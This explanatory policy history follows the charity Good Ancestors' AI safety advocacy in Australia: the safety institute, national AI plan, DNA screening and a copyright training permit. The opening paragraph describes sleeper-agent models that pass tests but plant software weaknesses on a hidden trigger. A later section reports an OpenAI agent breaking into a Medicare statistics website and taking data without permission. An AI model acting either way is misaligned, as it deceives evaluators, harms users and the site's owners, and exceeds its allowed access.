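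The charity also warned about "sleeper agents", models that behave well in tests but misbehave in response to a hidden trigger, such as a date or a keyword. A coding assistant of this kind could pass a government's checks and later plant weaknesses in the software it helped to write. The charity thought officials had banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from government devices for traditional security reasons, without considering the risk of sleeper agents. No test for sleeper agents existed, and the charity suggested that a publicly funded institute could work on the problem.

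It also wanted critical infrastructure law to cover every data centre that trains or runs AI models, whichever industries it serves. It asked for a national AI crisis plan, separate from the one for cyber attacks, that would cover how to contain a model or shut down agents. The government later replied that its general crisis framework would continue to guide the response to major AI incidents, and that it would consider how AI fitted into that framework.

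### Meetings with the assistant minister's office

Good Ancestors was also talking to the government privately. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released some of its emails under freedom of information law, with most of the names blacked out. The emails mainly concern the office of Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy.

The charity met the office on 23 July 2025 and wrote that afternoon to answer what it called the minister's "provocation". It argued that even without regulation, Australia could speed up technical safety research and invent the "airbags and crumple zones of AI". It also described a short AI Act that would require developers and deployers to follow international safety standards, as Australia already required for aircraft and cars. The next day it suggested that the government might like the idea of "accelerating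 safety rather than blocking AI progress", a description it drew from the new American AI policy.

Good Ancestors sent the office the stress test on the day of publication and later had what it called a helpful conversation with the department about it. In November the charity helped to arrange a breakfast demonstration of AI misuse at Parliament House, where the assistant minister said he wanted to hear more from it while the government wrote its National AI Plan. On 17 November the charity asked for the plan to include a safety institute and a system for reporting AI incidents. It pointed out that Anthropic had just voluntarily revealed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to do most of the work in a hacking campaign.

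Staff from the charity met an adviser at Parliament House on 20 November and afterwards sent over a proposal for an institute, which they had written about a year earlier with the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI research organisation. At 8.27 am on 24 November, Charlton's office asked the charity for a chat. By 11.15 the charity had sent a quotation for the office to use, calling a world-leading institute "one of the best ways to keep Australians safe". The government announced the institute the next day.

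These are signs of good access, since the charity could get a meeting within days and the office wanted its endorsement. They are weaker evidence of influence, because ministers may have decided on the institute well before the November meeting, and offices often seek outside praise for decisions they have already made.

The charity then tried to help with recruitment. On 9 December it told the office that it had collected almost 150 responses from AI safety specialists about what would attract them to the institute or deter them. It thought direct contact was essential because such people do not browse public service job advertisements. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026), which gives the number of respondents as 139, reported that they were excited about the institute but worried that bureaucracy would deter the best candidates.

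### An institute without powers

The government asked the institute to study both "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developer built it, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when somebody uses it. The institute would test frontier models, publish research, work with foreign institutes and share its findings with regulators, who would report gaps in the law back to it. If this worked, somebody would finally be responsible for looking for dangers that no regulator covered.

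The institute would have no power to act on what it found. Good Ancestors had proposed the same limit, but it had also wanted an AI Act. The National AI Plan, which the government published on 2 December 2025, included the institute but not the Act. Existing laws would remain the basis for regulating AI, and each regulator would handle AI in its own field. The plan's safety chapter does not mention the mandatory guardrails that ministers had proposed 15 months earlier. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* called the decision a reversal and quoted Malcolm Thatcher, a specialist in digital risk, who thought the government had "dropped the ball". Ministers did promise to intervene if more regulation proved necessary.

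Some of the institute's supporters expected it to do more. A union leader welcomed the government's commitment to an institute able to "hold developers accountable", according to techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*. The institute could do so only indirectly, by giving evidence to a regulator that had a law to enforce.

The Australian Government (2026) set out the institute's budget on 1 April 2026, in its response to the Senate committee that had reported in November 2024. The institute would get $29.8 million over four years, and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. That is about $7.5 million a year over the first four years, slightly below the $8 million to $50 million range that Good Ancestors had requested. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, the money would pay for about 30 people and leave nothing for computing.

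Canada started its institute with C$50 million over five years, about the same per person as Australia's. Singapore gave the job to a university centre it had launched in 2022 with S$50 million. Britain spent far more, starting with £100 million in 2023, and did not make its institute a regulator either. But testing a frontier model costs just as much for a small country as for a large one. With this budget, Australia would have to choose a few problems and share the rest of the work with its partners.

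The government answered the senators' recommendations in groups, without accepting or rejecting each one, and repeated that existing laws were the foundation. Good Ancestors was still pleased with the institute. In February it had told an adviser that it was enjoying having good news to report in media interviews.

The institute's first publication, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, came out in August 2026. It examines what can go wrong when AI agents from different organisations interact, and who is in a position to prevent it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the study from the Gradient Institute, the charity's partner on the earlier proposal.

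### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a public website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took information without permission. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. It apologised for the breach and its slow response. The Associated Press reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government* (2026) that it was unclear whether the breach had violated any Australian law.

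This was close to the case that Good Ancestors had described ten months earlier. In the charity's example, a court would have to divide the blame between a developer and a separate company using the agent. This case was simpler in that respect because the agent was OpenAI's own, but the legal position was still uncertain. An official inquiry recommended that the government consider changing the law, including the criminal law, and ministers accepted all of its recommendations.

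Prime Minister Anthony Albanese began to move away from the National AI Plan before he knew about the breach. On 15 July he promised mandatory national standards for AI, which a new Office of AI in his department would write. He admitted that the government had so far dealt with AI issue by issue and sector by sector, according to Computer Weekly. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that he expected to bring legislation to parliament in early 2027. At that stage the standards were largely about data centres, energy, water and copyright. Albanese said he did not want to legislate for every possible risk, because Australia might then miss out on investment.

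After the breach, the plan moved much closer to what the campaigners had asked for. On 10 November Albanese announced a safety regulator and standards set in law for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to keep their models secure throughout development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents to the government, including cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that frontier models would also face independent checks.

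An AI agent exposed a gap in existing law three months before anyone told the government, and Good Ancestors had described the same weakness in writing the year before. The delay did little damage because the agent had picked a statistics website. A defender of the Productivity Commission's approach could still say that it had worked, since the government relied on existing law until it found the gap and then decided to fill it. The government has yet to set the penalties for companies that break the new standards.

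## DNA screening and a permit for AI training, 2026

In early 2026 ministers were still relying on existing laws to deal with AI, so Good Ancestors asked them to use one to let the agriculture department allow imports of custom-made DNA only from suppliers that check their orders. AI companies had little reason to object, since the rule would require nothing of them. In May the charity also gave ministers a plan to let those companies train models in Australia without the risk of copyright lawsuits, which they badly wanted.

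### Controlling the material

Researchers buy made-to-order DNA and RNA from specialist suppliers for work on vaccines, crops and medicine. A few of these orders could help someone build a pathogen. In gene synthesis screening, the supplier checks what a customer has ordered and, if the order raises concern, who the customer is.

Good Ancestors had asked New South Wales for DNA screening in 2023. Two years later it took the idea to federal ministers, according to emails from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. On 20 November 2025 the charity sent Charlton's office a paper on synthetic DNA and drafted a passage for the National AI Plan announcing compulsory screening of all imports. It called the change "very achievable and free". An adviser replied that evening that they had followed up with the department. The plan mentioned a group of agencies, led by Home Affairs, working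 on AI and synthetic biology, but in February 2026 the charity was still asking for the screening rule.

On 4 May 2026 Australians for AI Safety sent an open letter to the agriculture minister, Julie Collins. More than 125 people signed it, including Sadler, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, the federal MP Kate Chaney and an employee of Anthropic. Some signatories worked on biosecurity or public health, while others were students, teachers or retired, so the total is a poor measure of how many experts agreed.

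They argued that anyone who wants to make a biological weapon needs both knowledge and materials. The knowledge used to be harder to get, but AI was making it easier. They argued that governments should therefore control the materials, which Australia could do at the border. Its import system, BICON, already set conditions on permits for biological material. The permits did not yet require buyers to use a supplier that screens, but the Director of Biosecurity could add that condition without new legislation.

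The signatories also called on Collins to act on the responsibility that the National AI Plan gave regulators. The letter made three recommendations:

1. Every BICON permit for synthetic DNA or RNA should require a supplier that screens orders and, when it finds a sequence of concern, checks the customer's identity and legitimacy. The department should have a way to verify that suppliers comply.
2. Applicants for higher-risk permits should be a priority for the "fit and proper person" test, a government background check, and the department should publish criteria for using it.
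3. The department should review the whole system with other agencies, including the AISI, and with scientists, industry and civil society.

### How good was the evidence?

The signatories based their claim about knowledge on the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that general-purpose models can give expert-level guidance on biological and chemical weapons. Good Ancestors had contributed to that report. The signatories also cited a study in which a model beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. The study's question-and-answer test measured the quality of advice, and a novice with good advice can still fail in the laboratory.

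They added that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards. That figure is hard to interpret because many of those tools may have no dangerous use. Developers themselves have warned that their models might help novices if the models had no safeguards, and those warnings are more relevant to the argument.

If screening costs as little as the signatories said, the case for it does not require certainty about any of this. They argued that it would place no additional burden on Australian researchers, businesses or the regulator, because suppliers do the checks before dispatch, free screening tools exist and the major suppliers already screen voluntarily. This is probably right about most orders, but a laboratory that uses a cheaper supplier without screening would have to switch, and the department would have to verify suppliers, run background checks and carry out the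 review. The signatories based their claim of low cost on a British study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, whose director of biosecurity policy, Cassidy Nelson, was the first person on their list.

The legal power may also be less certain than the signatories suggested. Import conditions usually protect the country from pests and diseases carried by the goods. Custom DNA may be harmless on arrival but dangerous because of what a buyer might do with it later. The signatories thought the science now gave officers reasonable grounds to treat unscreened imports as an unacceptable risk under the Biosecurity Act, but the department's lawyers would have to agree. A permit condition would also do little about people who ignore the permit system, unless border officers catch them.

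An import rule does not cover DNA made in Australia. The signatories acknowledged this, and named benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, as another emerging problem. They asked the department to include both in its review. In February the charity had gone further and asked the government to regulate the synthesisers.

### Caution in Canberra and abroad

Officials already knew about the gap. According to Department of Home Affairs minutes of 30 January 2026, the agriculture department told other agencies that most "traditional" DNA suppliers had a good screening record, but falling costs had brought new companies into the industry. The same officials described education as an American and European alternative to more burdensome rules. Everyone at the meeting stressed the need to balance regulation with innovation. Collins does not appear to have replied publicly to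 the letter.

The signatories told Collins that four other jurisdictions were taking steps towards screening requirements. They cited an American presidential order, a New Zealand bill, a European Commission proposal and voluntary British guidance. A month later, life scientists, security experts and former White House officials were still calling for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Australia would therefore be an early mover if it acted, as the charity had said when it told ministers they could lead the world. A screening rule, unlike a rule on frontier models, would not depend on a foreign developer's cooperation. Australian buyers could keep ordering from the large suppliers that already screen, and other suppliers would have to start screening or lose their Australian customers.

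### Why AI companies wanted the law to change

Developers copy huge amounts of text, images and music to train a model. The law firm Hamilton Locke explains in *No free pass for AI* that this usually breaches copyright in Australia unless the owners agree. The United States has a broader defence called fair use, but courts there are still deciding how far it covers AI training.

A text and data mining exception would remove the obstacle by letting developers train on protected works without permission. The Productivity Commission had proposed one, but Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled it out in October 2025. The Attorney-General's Department then began examining paid collective licensing with a consultative body, the Copyright and AI Reference Group.

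By then Australia's land, renewable power and political stability had made it attractive to AI companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei met the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, in April 2026 to discuss plans that included data centres, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026). The company reportedly wanted 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, which Capital Brief's *‘Turning point’: Anthropic’s Australian ambitions collide with copyright wall* said was almost as much as the whole existing Australian industry. Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026) reported that by July Anthropic was tying a $21.6 billion investment to certainty about copyright.

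Accounts differ on whether Anthropic sought an exemption. Hamilton Locke wrote that it had not, and that it had complained only that it could not efficiently find and pay the many smaller rights holders. But The Next Web's *Australia's AI copyright fight now has a datacentre price tag* repeated a newspaper report that the company was seeking an exemption in return for investment.

### "A slightly uncomfortable landing"

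Good Ancestors entered this dispute on 25 March, when it emailed Charlton's office to say it had written a two-page brief on Anthropic's visit for politicians and journalists. It wrote in the email that the government could make a deal that benefited both investment and creators, and that this "would require movement on a copyright training exemption". The sender called this "a slightly uncomfortable landing for us", because the charity usually wanted more regulation of the AI industry, but still thought AI companies had the stronger arguments overall, provided somebody dealt with the main risks.

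In May the charity joined the Copyright and AI Reference Group and submitted a proposal for an Australian AI Training Scheme. It sent the draft to Charlton's office, which arranged a meeting and then introduced the charity to the Attorney-General's copyright adviser. On 22 June The Strategist published Sadler's argument for the scheme, *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026).

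Sadler argued that licensing alone could not work. A company could sign every licence available in Australia and still be sued by owners it could not find, many of them overseas. If it trained only on material it could easily license, its model would not be good enough to compete. Companies could instead train in the United States, or consider Canada or Japan. Australian creators would then get little or nothing from the training and often have no way to opt out.

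Sadler also wanted Australia to host training for the strategic benefits. He compared training to a fuel refinery and inference, which is running a finished model, to a petrol station. Both are useful, but the refinery gives its host an important place in the supply chain. On 21 May, the charity told the Attorney-General's office by email that Australia was losing "strategic leverage" by not hosting training. Sadler thought hosting it would also build the relationships Australia needed to keep its access to frontier models, which increasingly matter for national security.

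It is unclear how much leverage a host government would have, because by the time it threatened to withdraw a permit, thousands of jobs and a great deal of power infrastructure might depend on the company. The article also contained surprisingly little about safety, given the charity's concern with catastrophic risk. It allowed for "other conditions of national interest" but did not name a safety test as one of them. The scheme would also speed up the building of large data centres for frontier training, which is in tension with the charity's earlier suggestion of a treaty that could cap what AI systems can do.

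### The permit and the fund

Under the scheme, a company that wanted to train models in Australia would get a permit if it paid the government a fee, let Australian rights holders opt out, followed the government's expectations for data centres and met any other national-interest conditions. In return, copyright law would no longer restrict its training, and the government would help it get electricity sooner.

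A separate fund would pay Australian creators. Sadler modelled it on the public lending right, under which the government compensates authors and publishers for sales lost to library lending. The money would come from general government revenue, so the permit fees would not go directly to creators.

Suppose a company trains a model in Queensland on millions of books, including one by a novelist in Hobart. Under ordinary licensing, it would have to find the novelist, agree on a price and do the same for every other author. With a permit, it would pay the government and could use the novel unless the novelist had opted out. The fund could pay the novelist by its own formula, without anyone checking whether the novel was in the training data. An American novelist whose book was in the same data would have no right to opt out and no claim on the fund.

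Sadler called this separation "decoupling". It would let the government charge companies whatever access to Australia was worth to them, and pay creators a larger or smaller sum. The charity also said decoupling would stop people from treating the fund as a disguised licensing scheme and would help with constitutional problems. An earlier Australian scheme ran into such problems in 1993, when the High Court struck down a levy on blank cassettes that would have compensated copyright owners, because the levy was a tax and parliament had put it in a law that also dealt with other matters.

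Decoupling carries a risk for creators, since a later government could keep the fees and cut the fund. Josephine Johnston, chief executive of the Copyright Agency, which represents authors, publishers and visual artists, said a similar fund that AI companies were promoting would put creators' rights "at the whim of future governments' priorities", according to Australasian Lawyer's *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*.

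### Is it a text and data mining exception?

The permit is best understood as a text and data mining exception that companies pay for. Sadler described it as "the opposite" of such an exception, because an exception gives companies a free pass and the permit would make them pay. The fee and conditions are real differences, and a paid exception may be a better bargain than a free one. But a permit holder could still copy protected works without asking the owners, which is the main thing that such an exception allows. The opt-out does not distinguish the permit either, because the European Union's exception also has one. The charity itself had said in March that a deal would need movement on an exemption.

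Rights holders reached the same conclusion in IMPF's *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (2026), dated 14 July. The signatories included the ABC, The Guardian, Nine and the music licensing body APRA AMCOS. They objected to an "AI Training Permit" and an "Australian Public Benefit Fund". These are almost exactly the charity's names for the two parts of its scheme, but the signatories attributed the idea to representatives of "the AI sector". Good Ancestors' known large funders are philanthropic, and in June it had replied to a journalist's inquiry by describing its record of calling for more AI regulation.

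Their objection was not only about money. Copyright gives an owner the right to refuse, and some would refuse at any price, because they fear damage to their reputation or a work has cultural significance for First Nations people. An opt-out shifts the burden to creators, who lose control if they do nothing. It works especially badly for knowledge that a community holds together. Morrow (2026) explains in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay* that copyright law is designed for a single author with a fixed work, and may not protect such knowledge at all. There may be no individual owner who can opt out for everyone.

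The rights holders also denied that licensing had failed, pointing to the deals AI companies were already signing. Sadler answered that the permit would not let companies get around paywalls, so they would still have to pay for protected material and private datasets. This would preserve some of the market, but a writer whose work is openly available online would have much less to sell, because companies would no longer need the writer's permission.

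Treaties generally require a country to give foreign authors the same copyright protection as its own, and the rights holders said that a fund for Australians alone would break this rule. Decoupling gives Sadler a possible reply. The public lending right can favour Australian authors because it is a cultural payment outside copyright, and a truly separate fund might do the same. But the more separate the fund is, the harder it is to call it compensation for the training. The opt-out is harder to defend, because it concerns copying itself and Sadler offered it only to Australian rights holders.

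Creators still have to answer Sadler's point that refusing the permit would not keep Australian books out of models that companies train in the United States. Dean Ormston, head of APRA AMCOS, accused AI companies of using their size to make governments abandon the obligation to pay, one country at a time. If he is right, each country that accepts a cheap deal weakens creators everywhere else. Ormston did want training to happen in Australia under proper licences, and said, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price."

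### The Greens, Pocock and Husic

In the Australian Greens' *Australia Cannot Become a Dumping Ground for Big AI* (2026), Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young, who chairs a Senate inquiry into AI and data centres, objected to Anthropic's lobbying. She said AI companies should pay for copyrighted material as everyone else does, and that the government would be betraying people if it reversed its promise. She compared AI to mining because companies would take large amounts of energy, water and data, and she wanted a moratorium on the largest new data centres until the country had proper rules. Good Ancestors had long made a similar argument about frontier models.

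Pocock, who had supported the campaign for a safety institute, also opposed granting a copyright exemption in return for industry spending. In late June he said he had learned of an industry push for such a deal, offering at least $50 billion for data centres and about $350 million a year for creators. He called it the "ultimate dirty deal". The government said his account was inaccurate.

Husic agreed with Sadler that Australia had something valuable to offer but thought the government was moving too fast. "We have negotiating leverage here", the former minister said, warning against a hasty deal that the country might regret. A government that can wait may get better terms, and mistakes would be hard to undo, because a model keeps what it has learned even if parliament later changes the law. Sadler believed the opportunity would soon pass. Husic's view gained some support in September,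 when Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre deal without any change to copyright law, though it was expected to use the site only to run its models. OpenAI, however, would not consider training in Australia until the law changed, according to Mediaweek's *OpenAI’s Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026).

### What the government decided

On 15 July Prime Minister Albanese appeared to side with the creators. In *AI in Australia's interests*, he said that no company should train AI on Australian work without the artist's control, including "control of the price and value of their work", and that anything less was theft. Sadler's permit could not meet that standard, because the government would set the fee and a creator's only choice would be to opt out.

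Albanese also promised to turn the March data centre expectations into law. Large new centres would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out and pay for any extra water infrastructure. Companies would have to meet these conditions with or without a training permit, so there was less left to require of them through the permit.

The speech did not settle how artists would get their control. Albanese still wanted companies to develop AI in Australia, and Rowland's consultation continued. In September, Pocock tabled a leaked government consultation document called "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes its two options:

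- AI companies could train on any unprotected Australian material once they had signed deals with enough rights companies.
- Companies would make deals with industry bodies, which could also license the work of creators who were not their members.

Under either option, creators who wanted to stay out would have to protect their work digitally. The opposition's Michaelia Cash called this an exception "with an opt-out bolted on". The government replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation. Sadler's scheme also had an opt-out, but it would have companies pay the government instead of rights holders.

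The leak drew objections from groups abroad. In October, News/Media Alliance (2026) and other groups wrote to Albanese to oppose any plan that let companies train AI in return for paying into a fund or signing a set number of deals. All 23 members of the Creators' Rights Alliance, a British coalition of creators' groups, objected to the opt-out (*Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government*, 2026). In a letter of 2 November, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) warned that if companies trained models under such rules, they might be unable to sell them in Europe or the United States, which would weaken the economic case for training them in Australia.

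The government had not released a bill by then. It was also considering a statutory licence, which would let companies use works without permission if they paid for them. That would keep the compulsory access in Sadler's scheme but drop the decoupling, since companies would be paying to use the works. Later in November APRA launched a public campaign called "Not theirs to take" against the changes.
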